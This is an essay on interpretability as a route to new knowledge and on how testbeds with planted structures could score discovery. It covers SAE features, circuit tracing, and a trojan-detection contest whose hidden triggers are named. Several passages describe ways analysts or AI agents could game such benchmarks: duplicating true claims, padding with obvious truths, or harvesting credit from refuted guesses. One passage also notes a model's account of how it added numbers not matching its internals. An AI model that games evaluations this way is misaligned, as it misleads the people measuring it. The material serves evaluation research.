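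They then suppressed these features and added one for "green", taken from another poem. This changed the last word of the line, but only if they made the edit at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed words in the middle of the line, so the planned ending affected the words leading up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added a feature for either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of their edits, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

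This is good evidence of an unanticipated algorithm, at the fourth degree of foreknowledge, but it may not apply to many other models. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same thing in three families of open models. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three, and more easily in larger models. But when Ma and Rui patched activations, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information. If they had only used probes, planning would have looked nearly universal.

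In the addition result, one group of features estimates the size of 36 + 59 and reaches "near 92". Another detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum must end in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This description did not match the features that had produced the answer.

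The researchers found that the feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements, in a column of business costs and in academic references, where few people would have thought to look for it. One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960. The year of a volume is therefore 1959 plus its number. For volume 36 that is 1995, and calculating the last digit requires adding 6 and 9. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

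### Hypotheses about headlines and speeches

Interpretability tools can also help researchers study a collection of texts. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) start with an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. A language model converts each headline into a list of numbers, and an SAE learns features from those lists. The researchers select the features that best predict clicks and have a language model describe each one. Each description, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked", is a hypothesis about what attracts readers.

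On real data, this method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as earlier methods based on language models, with a tenth to a hundredth of the computation. Movva and colleagues also report new findings on headlines and on differences between the parties in US congressional speeches, two subjects that others had already studied closely. To measure how much the method missed, they needed planted testbeds, in this case artificial datasets with known hypotheses. Its F1 score on these was at least 0.06 higher than those of the methods it was compared with.

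The analyst specifies the outcome but not the concept, so this is roughly the second degree of foreknowledge. Some findings are unsurprising. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, a 2026 extension of the method, reports that Democrats in Congress criticise Republicans more than Republicans do. It also reports that Republicans more often ask for unanimous consent to routine Senate business, which may only reflect who was running the Senate at the time.

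Some patterns cancel out overall, so the extension lets researchers examine differences within a policy area or period. Suppose 30% of Republican speeches on health mention costs, compared with 10% of Democratic ones, and the figures are reversed for defence. If each party divides its speeches equally between the two subjects, both mention costs in 20% of their speeches overall, which hides the difference. Splitting the speeches by subject would reveal it, but the researcher first has to suspect that subject matters.

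*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies a similar approach to the answers of different language models. One of its hypotheses is about corrupted characters, a difference few people would have predicted. Searches this broad also produce chance findings, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues for pairing such searches with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses at once.

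### Proteins and Alzheimer's disease

Many of the clearest features found so far in protein models correspond to facts biologists already know, though a model trained on raw biological data might also contain facts that no biologist knows. AMIR Lab, a group at Georgia Tech, traced circuits in ESM2, a model trained on protein sequences, using the same kind of transcoder as Lindsey and colleagues. The group found features for the active sites of enzymes and for a short pattern common to kinases, a large family of enzymes. In a small protein called GB1, a beneficial mutation activated an additional feature related to stability, while a harmful one switched off most of the circuit.

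ESM2 learned these patterns without anyone describing them to it. Finding them in the model was unexpected, but the patterns themselves were already known. AMIR Lab acknowledges that people's ability to interpret features is limited by what they already know about biology. A feature for an unknown mechanism would match no known biology and could easily be mistaken for noise.

A database used as a check has the same limitation. If a feature responds to 50 proteins and the database lists 48 of them as kinases, the feature is probably a kinase detector. The other two may be errors, or kinases that nobody has recorded. Unrecorded kinases would be a discovery, but they would count as errors in a comparison with the database until somebody studied them.

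Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, comes closer to reporting a new fact about the world. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Pleiades, a model built by the company Prima Mente, takes these fragments and their methylation (chemical tags that help control which genes are active) as input. Prima Mente had trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined what the classifier relied on.

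The researchers expected the classifier to rely on methylation, which earlier studies had linked to the disease. Using supervised probes, they could read both methylation and fragment length from the model's activations. They then trained an SAE and estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's decisions. Nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

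To test this without the model, they calculated seven measures of fragment length in 354 genome regions, giving 2,478 candidates. They kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the training data and fitted a simple statistical classifier to them. The table shows how well this and similar classifiers did on 25 people from a separate study. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so random guessing scores 0.5.

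| Measures used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three, but with only 25 people the intervals overlap a good deal. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset, which suggests it isn't detecting brain disease in general. Goodfire warns that fragment length might still reflect how the samples were collected, much as the bone-age models relied on a hospital's tag. An SAE can show that the classifier uses length, but not why length differs between patients and healthy people. Goodfire says validation in larger groups is under way and that establishing a biological mechanism would take experiments.

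Fragment length was already on the list of variables for the probes, and cancer researchers were already using it, but nobody had expected it to matter so much for Alzheimer's. Like the porters' key in the lift example, it was a familiar concept in an unexpected role. It also shows how a microscope could be useful, because doctors could measure fragment length without running Pleiades.

The Picower Institute at MIT reports that another model, FINGERS-7B, has identified new markers of Alzheimer's at a stage that can precede memory symptoms by ten years or more. Because new biomarkers can also come from a model's predictions, this result is evidence for microscope AI only if the markers came from studying the model's internals.

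### What the checks can confirm

The table compares the main findings. A finding can be new knowledge about the world or about the model, and only the first kind would be useful to doctors or chess players.

| Finding | What the analysts specified | Main check | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess plans (Schut and colleagues) | That a direction separates chosen lines from rejected ones | Grandmasters' scores | Possibly some of the plans |
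| Rhyme planning (Lindsey and colleagues) | The task; they expected improvisation | Intervention | How the model writes |
| Addition in references (Lindsey and colleagues) | Ordinary sums | Intervention | Where the model adds |
| Surprise and clicks (Movva and colleagues) | The outcome | Statistical tests | A role for a familiar concept |
| Protein patterns (AMIR Lab) | The proteins to examine | Known biology | Where known facts appear |
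| Fragment length (Goodfire) | The disease and a list of candidate signals | 25 people from another study | A possible sign of disease |

Interventions give the strongest evidence, but they show only what a model uses, so a model that relied on a false belief would pass the same test. Teaching a concept to people shows that they can learn it. In chess, the right answer was defined as AlphaZero's own move, which is a reasonable standard only because AlphaZero plays so well. Laboratory work can explain why a sign of disease appears, but it is slow and must start from a short list of candidates.

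### Why nobody can count the misses

Without a planted answer, checking what a search found can't show how much it missed. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say the model may not have planned ahead in the other poems, or their transcoder may have lacked the right features. They also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

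The chess study has a similar gap. Its first filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and nobody knows how many of those were real. A concept that an earlier version of AlphaZero can't learn from examples may be meaningless, or it may be the kind of knowledge furthest from what people know.

Ecologists have a way of estimating how many animals they haven't seen, and analysts could try it on concepts. If two independent searches confirm $n_1$ and $n_2$ findings, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

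$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} .$$

If one search found 40 concepts and another found 30, with 12 in common, that would suggest a total of 100. This estimate assumes that every concept is equally easy to find, which is unlikely, since SAEs find common features much more easily than rare ones.

Suppose a model of patient records relies on 20 common signs of disease and 80 rare ones, and each of two searches has a 90% chance of finding any common sign and a 10% chance of finding any rare one. On average, each search finds 26 signs, 17 of which the other search also finds. The formula gives an estimated total of about 40. Together the searches have found 35 signs, so the analysts would think they had nearly all of them, when they had missed 65 of the 100.

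## How a testbed could reward findings nobody asked for

The builder of a planted testbed can count the structures a search missed. But most scoring rules give analysts little reason to look for anything the builder hasn't described, and a small change to the rules can reverse the ranking of two analysts.

### Ten structures, three of them disclosed

Suppose a builder plants ten structures in a network and discloses three. Analyst A reports only those three. Analyst B makes nine reports. Two match disclosed structures, three match some of the seven withheld ones, and four match nothing on the builder's list. The builder then tests those four by editing the network, and two pass.

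| Measure | A | B, judged by the list | B, after the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on disclosed structures | 3/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Recall on withheld structures | 0/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| Precision | 3/3 | 5/9 | 7/9 |
| True reports minus false ones | 3 | 1 | 5 |

When findings are scored against the list, A has perfect precision and wins on the last row, although it found nothing the builder hadn't already disclosed. After the tests, B wins on the last row without having done any more work. B's recall doesn't change, because the two surviving extras were never planted. The builder could add them to the list, which would raise B's recall on undisclosed structures to 5/9. But A's share of all the known structures would then fall from 3/10 to 3/12 because of B's findings.

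The result therefore depends on whether anyone can recognise a true structure that the builder did not plant, which is the main difficulty in rewarding discovery.

### Withholding part of the list

Researchers have already built testbeds with withheld answers. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest based on an image classifier with 16 trojans, each of which makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger is present in the image. A fork, for instance, could make it answer "cicada". The organisers disclosed 12 of the trojans and kept the triggers of the other four secret until the contest ended. Two of the five entries named all four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two named three, and one named only the spoon.

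These are good results, but the entrants knew how many secret trojans there were and that their triggers were natural features of images, which puts the task at the second degree of foreknowledge. Both perfect entries also compared the network with an ordinary one without trojans. This is an effective way to game a withheld list, because it isolates whatever the builder added. But it discards what someone using a microscope would want, which is whatever the two networks share, including anything unexpected that both learned from ordinary images.

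Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, hid irregularities in functions instead of networks. An automated interpreter, an AI agent that can only choose inputs and read outputs, has to describe each function. In 15% of the numeric functions, *FIND* replaces the values on part of the input range with noise around the function's average. Some of these intervals are only 5 to 20 units long, in a range from −128 to 128. Other functions give the capital of any country except those in one region.

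The interpreters did not reliably notice the irregularities. Schwettmann and colleagues found that the descriptions captured a function's overall behaviour but missed local details, and that even the best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Agents have improved much since 2023, so the failure rate is out of date, but the design of the test still matters. In the instructions for numeric functions, the researchers told the agent that the function might behave differently over some interval and asked for the interval's bounds. An agent that missed a small irregularity after this hint would probably do no better without it.

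The main score for numeric functions also makes a small irregularity easy to ignore. If $f$ is the true function and $g$ is the agent's version in code, the agent passes when

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-g(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^2\right]} < 0.1 .$$

If a function is $f(x) = x$ with the values between 15 and 25 replaced by numbers close to zero, an agent that answers "$x$ everywhere" has an error of about 0.003 and passes easily. The same answer could fail if the replaced interval were longer and near the end of the range, where the values are larger.

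FIND also contains structure that its builders didn't plant. A language model called Vicuna implements some of its functions, such as one that rates how closely a word relates to mathematics. Schwettmann and colleagues note that such a function might rate "men" higher than "women" because of a bias in Vicuna. An agent that reported this would have found something real, but the scoring covers only the irregularities its builders planted.

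A withheld list is also of little use if the analyst has already seen it. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task inside a language model. They compared its explanations with six published analyses, and the agent seemed competitive with the human experts. One of these analyses concerns sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit, it listed the components and their functions from memory. For another task, it ran no experiments and still guessed an algorithm much like the published one.

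To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with shuffled ones. If $\alpha$ is the share of shuffled data, the agent received

$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{real result} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled result} .$$

Accuracy fell sharply once $\alpha$ was above 0.7, so the agent was not working from memory alone. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed. The agent may have found the answer despite the noise, or it may have remembered it. Builders can keep the agent from relying on memory by planting new structures for each round, but an agent could still guess which kinds of structure builders tend to plant.

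### Crediting true findings that are not on the list

Published answers can also be wrong. One analysis that Haklay and colleagues used labels a component as attending to the previous word. Their agent didn't consistently find this pattern, and in a check on 150 texts, the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Scoring the agent on agreement with the published analysis would have penalized it for noticing the discrepancy.

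Benchmarks for AI agents that do scientific research have the same problem. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), agents try to rediscover a published finding, and any claim that the source paper doesn't support counts as a false positive. In *EurekaBench* (2026), extra findings get no credit unless they answer a question in the rubric.

The closest thing to a solution uses tables of data instead of neural networks. *Searching for What Matters* (2026), from a team at Virginia Tech and Amazon, introduced OpenHypBench, which has 15 large artificial datasets containing 351 planted mechanisms. An agent receives a dataset and an outcome, such as whether a customer leaves, but isn't told which of more than 50 variables matter or how many mechanisms there are. Some variables are decoys, which correlate with real causes but have no effect of their own.

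The builders keep the full set of rules that generated the data, so they can test any claim an agent makes, planted or not. Suppose an agent claims that customers are 6 percentage points more likely to leave if their last purchase was more than 47 days ago. The evaluator sets the time since the last purchase, $T$, to a value above the threshold and then to one below it, generates the outcome $Y$ both ways for 60,000 simulated customers, and calculates

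$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid do(T = t_1), c\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid do(T = t_0), c\right] ,$$

where $do$ means that the evaluator sets the value instead of observing it, and $c$ is any condition in the claim, such as "for customers under 30". The claimed size must be within 10% of the measured one, so a claim of 6 points is correct if $\tau$ is between about 5.5 and 6.7. A claim that passes counts towards precision even if nobody planted it. Recall counts only the planted mechanisms. B's scores in the last column of the earlier table follow the same rule.

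| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HypAgent, the team's own agent | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Claude Code | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| A language model that can't run code | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Searching for correlations | 0.00 | 0.01 |

HypAgent missed 172 mechanisms. In 119 of these cases, it identified a relevant variable but got the form or size of the effect wrong. A testbed that gave full credit for identifying a relevant variable would have hidden most of these failures.

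The third row shows one way to game the test. A language model that couldn't run any analysis still recovered a third of the planted mechanisms. Claude Opus 4.8 had proposed the candidates for planting and Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for them, so the two may well rate similar mechanisms as plausible. An agent could also inflate its precision by repeating a true claim under different conditions. The evaluator removes duplicates, but it treats two claims as different if their conditions differ, so an agent could report one true effect separately for each of ten age groups and have it counted as ten true reports.

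OpenHypBench's builders also have an advantage over a network's builder. They wrote every rule behind the data, so any true claim missing from their list must follow from those rules. A trained network contains structure that its builder did not write. The builder can still edit the network and measure the effect, but someone has to decide whether the result supports the analyst's description.

*TruthInsightBench* (2026) scores the evidence for an agent's claims, so it doesn't need an answer key. Agents receive real scientific data and a neutral goal, and a language model judges whether they took steps such as testing controls and checking robustness. A finding that nobody expected can therefore earn credit. All four agents tested scored between 58 and 60 out of 100. They earned about 35 of 45 points for documenting their evidence, but only about 2 of 15 for testing controls and almost none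 of the 10 for confirming a result on other data. This means an agent can earn more than half the total points by carefully documenting claims it has hardly tested.

### Null models

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods need the same kind of test, because many of them produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In one demonstration, a probe on an untrained language model's activations could partly predict whether film reviews were positive or negative.

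A testbed could include a null model alongside each planted one and ask analysts to examine both without telling them which is which. Suppose B's procedure makes nine reports on the planted network and an average of four on null models. Then about four of the nine are probably false. Making this estimate doesn't require a list of true structures, so unexpected discoveries count the same as planted ones.

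Builders have to choose the right null, though. *Dead Salmons* suggests several, including randomising one block of a network, rotating its activations at random and using a copy from partway through training. Each tests something different. For example, if a probe works equally well on a network with only its later layers randomised, the information was already present in the earlier layers.

Researchers already use null models, such as the partly random SAEs described earlier. Chanin also scored three deliberately damaged SAEs, one with its directions shuffled, and added tasks about planted features that the SAEs were too small to have learned. *ICE* (2026) applies the idea to explanations that highlight the important words in a text. It compares the highlighted words with 50 random sets of words from the same text and corrects for the number of tests.

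An analyst could game a null model with random weights by checking whether the network performs any task and reporting nothing if it doesn't. We would then learn nothing about false reports on trained networks. A better control would be a network trained in the same way on data without the planted structure. But such a network contains plenty of other real structure, so not every report on it would be false. Even if a null model shows that a procedure produces false reports, we can't tell from it which of B's four extras are false.

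### Charging for false reports

*AuditBench* ignores wrong guesses as long as one of up to ten is right. The last row of the table for A and B uses the opposite approach and subtracts a point for each false report. More generally, a testbed could give one point for a true report and subtract $c$ points for a false one. If an analyst thinks that a report has a probability $p$ of being true, submitting it is worthwhile when

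$$p - c(1-p) > 0 , \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c} .$$

If the penalty for a false report is $c = 1$, analysts should report anything more likely true than false. With $c = 9$, they should be at least 90% sure, and with $c = 0.25$, 20% is enough. A high penalty discourages reports of unfamiliar structure, which a test of discovery is meant to encourage, because such structure usually looks doubtful at first. The right penalty depends on how much work it takes to check a false lead. It should be low if the check is a quick edit to the network and high if it is a clinical trial.

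Statisticians can also limit the share of false reports directly. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a method that gives every SAE feature a fake copy, called a knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the real features but no extra information about the label, which in this case was whether a film review was positive. A classifier is fitted to the real features and the copies together, and each feature gets the score

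$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j| ,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight on the real feature and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ the weight on its copy. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of large negative scores is therefore a good estimate of how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The method keeps features with scores of at least $\tau$, the smallest threshold $t$ for which

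$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j \ge t} \le q .$$

With $q = 0.1$, Enkhbayar kept 129 of 512 features. At most 11 features could have had equally large negative scores, because $12/129$ is just under 0.1 and $13/129$ is just over.

The test guarantees that, on average, no more than 10% of the features it keeps are false. This guarantee assumes that the fake copies reproduce how the real features behave, but Enkhbayar modelled the features with a bell curve, which fits poorly because SAE features are usually zero. The test also needs a label for every text. It covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, so it would have missed most rare ones. As with a probe, passing the test doesn't show that the language model uses the feature.

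Analysts can easily game a limit on the proportion of false reports by adding obvious truths. An analyst who reports nine obvious truths and one wild guess will have only 10% false reports even if the guess is wrong. Builders could prevent this by calculating the proportion separately for reports of structure that nobody had disclosed or expected, but they would need a record of what people expected.

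### Sealing a record of what the builder expects

Before anyone examines the network, the builder could write down the variables, encodings and algorithms they expect it to contain, with a probability for each, and give the record to someone else. A finding would count as unanticipated if it passed its tests and the record either omitted it or gave it a low probability. A record from 2022 would have shown whether the "mine" and "yours" encoding in Othello-GPT was unexpected. Lindsey and colleagues say they expected their model to improvise its rhymes, and a record made beforehand would have let readers confirm this.

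This is still only a proposal for interpretability testbeds, but other fields have related practices. *Dead Salmons* cites preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the data, as one of psychology's responses to a wave of false findings. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, urged interpretability researchers to state clear hypotheses that evidence could refute, because they thought the field relied too much on intuition. In preregistration, the analyst commits to a plan, whereas a sealed record from the testbed's builder would fix in advance which findings count as new.

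The builder could game the record by leaving it nearly empty, which would make every finding look surprising, or by listing every possibility, which would hide real surprises. Scoring the probabilities afterwards would discourage both, and several outside experts could write their own records. Analysts could also game it by reporting true but trivial facts that no builder would bother to write down, such as how the network reacts to a double space.

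### Measuring surprise with a formula

Asking experts what they expect is slow, and they can't list every hypothesis in advance. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, used a language model's beliefs instead, in a system that searches datasets for surprising findings. For each hypothesis, they ask the model $n$ times whether it is true. If $k$ of the answers are "yes", they represent the model's belief about the probability $\theta$ that the hypothesis is supported as a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1:

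$$P_{\text{before}}(\theta) = \text{Beta}(1 + k,\; 1 + n - k) .$$

They then run the experiment, show the model the result, and ask $n$ more times. If $k'$ of the new answers are "yes", the updated belief is

$$P_{\text{after}}(\theta) = \text{Beta}(1 + k + k',\; 1 + 2n - k - k') .$$

Bayesian surprise measures how far the second curve has moved from the first:

$$\text{surprise} = \int_0^1 P_{\text{after}}(\theta)\, \ln \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\theta)}{P_{\text{before}}(\theta)}\, d\theta .$$

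The measure is zero if the curves are the same and grows as the evidence shifts belief towards values that had seemed unlikely. A finding counts only if the average belief also crosses 0.5.

Suppose the model answers "yes" 2 times out of 10 before the experiment and 9 times out of 10 after it. The curve before the experiment is Beta(3, 9), with an average of 0.25, and the curve after it is Beta(12, 10), with an average of 0.55. The average has crossed 0.5, and the surprise is about 2.4. If the model had answered "yes" only 7 times after the experiment, the second average would be 0.45 and the finding would not count, because the updated belief still includes the ten earlier answers.

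People with graduate training in science or engineering were also surprised by 67% of the findings from this search, compared with 11% when the search was guided by asking the model directly whether it was surprised. This suggests a language model could supply a rough record of expectations for any hypothesis an analyst reports. But the raters found the results of the different searches about equally interesting and useful, so surprise doesn't measure importance.

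It doesn't measure truth either. On OpenHypBench, AutoDiscovery had a precision of 0.21 and a recall of 0.38. The benchmark's builders suggest that AutoDiscovery's search may favour unexpected correlations over real but unsurprising causes.

Repetition can also inflate the measure. If the model's beliefs never change between experiments, ten versions of the same finding count as ten surprises. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that updating the starting beliefs with earlier evidence reduced the number of surprising findings by 37%. Proposing plausible hypotheses that turn out to be false can inflate the measure too. Agarwal and colleagues found that more of the surprises were shifts from belief to disbelief than from disbelief to belief. On a testbed, an analyst could propose sensible structures that the network lacks and get credit for a surprise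 each time one is refuted. A testbed that used the formula should therefore give credit only for structures that are present.

### Scoring explanations by the edits they predict

Rewarding surprise and penalizing false reports both require a reliable way to tell whether a reported structure is real. The most direct test is to have the analyst predict what an edit to the network will do, then make the edit. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained the model Qwen3-8B to predict the results of patching its own activations and removing parts of its input. Qwen3-8B predicted these results better than a different model with the same training.

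Other ways of scoring explanations more easily reward false ones. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words and then rebuilds the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the description only has to identify the activation, not correctly explain what it does. A false statement that the model is estimating the reader's social class could score as well as the true explanation if its wording leads to nearly the same rebuilt activation.

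Another common score measures how well an explanation predicts which words activate a feature. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a small model trained to make these predictions, which scored 0.526 on stored snippets of text. A version trained without any explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. A position-based rule that favoured the centre of the snippet scored 0.716, better than either. The researchers had preregistered a different test for this kind of shortcut, which was to give the trained model a blank explanation, and the model passed. A later control exposed the problem, so preregistering a test does not remove the need for further checks.

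Haklay and colleagues propose a test based on edits that needs no published answer. If two attention heads (components that move information between words) do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. One set of weights, $KQ$, determines where a head looks, and another, $OV$, determines what it passes on. The researchers swap each set separately and define the distance between two heads as

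$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{J_{KQ}(h_1, h_2)} + \sqrt{J_{OV}(h_1, h_2)}\right) ,$$

where $J$ measures how much the swap changes the predicted next word and is zero if nothing changes. They then check whether heads that the agent grouped together are closer to one another than to the heads in other groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the circuit that picks out "Mary", random groups scored −0.28, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and the published groups scored 0.21.

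This test can credit a grouping that nobody has published, which makes it promising for discovery. But it checks only the grouping, so an analyst could measure the distances, group the heads by them and attach any description. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept, and for one of the five circuits they tested, the scores were almost unrelated to agreement with the experts.

Scores based on edits can also prefer the worse of two explanations. Researchers usually test a circuit by keeping its components and replacing the signals from the rest of the network, either with signals from another prompt, with averages or with zeros. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely its output then matches that of the whole network:

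$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_M(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right] ,$$

where $p_M$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the whole network and the circuit give to each answer, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the same measure of difference as in Bayesian surprise. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared this with how often the circuit gives the network's own answer on new prompts. They compared only circuits of equal size, using signals from other prompts as replacements.

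In four tasks on ordinary language models, the circuit that scored better on faithfulness had fewer matching answers in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits. The gaps were mostly small, averaging 1 to 2 percentage points of matching answers. With zeros as replacements, the rate rose to between 38% and 44%, and for one method the average gap was nearly 12 points.

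We should expect some disagreement between faithfulness and whether a circuit picks the network's answer. Suppose the network gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The first is far more faithful, with a KL divergence of 0.02 compared with 0.31, but only the second picks the network's answer. It isn't obvious which circuit is the better account of the network.

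The results for networks with known mechanisms are harder to excuse. In one such network, when signals were replaced with zeros, an altered circuit scored better on faithfulness than the known mechanism in 72% of comparisons. On average, those altered circuits matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often than the known mechanism did. When the replacements were signals from other prompts, the altered circuit scored better in only 1% of comparisons.

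Geng and colleagues blame the replacements for the errors, because the components they kept depend on signals from the components they replaced. To test this, they took 100 persistent errors and restored some of the network's original signals. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals for which restoring the originals reversed the wrong choice, on new prompts as well. They tried up to 50 sets per case, so the result doesn't show that most restorations would help, but it is good evidence that the replacements contributed to these errors. Compact proofs avoid the problem but are feasible only for small networks.

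A testbed could reduce these errors by using several kinds of replacement and by having the builder choose the edits after the analysts submit their explanations. Its score should also measure improvement over always predicting "no change", because that prediction would be right 95% of the time if 95% of random edits left the output unchanged.

Even then, B's result might remain unsettled. Suppose one of the two surviving extras passes with every kind of replacement and the other passes only with zeros. B's precision is 7/9 if the second one counts and 6/9 if it doesn't, and we can't tell from the builder's list whether it should count.
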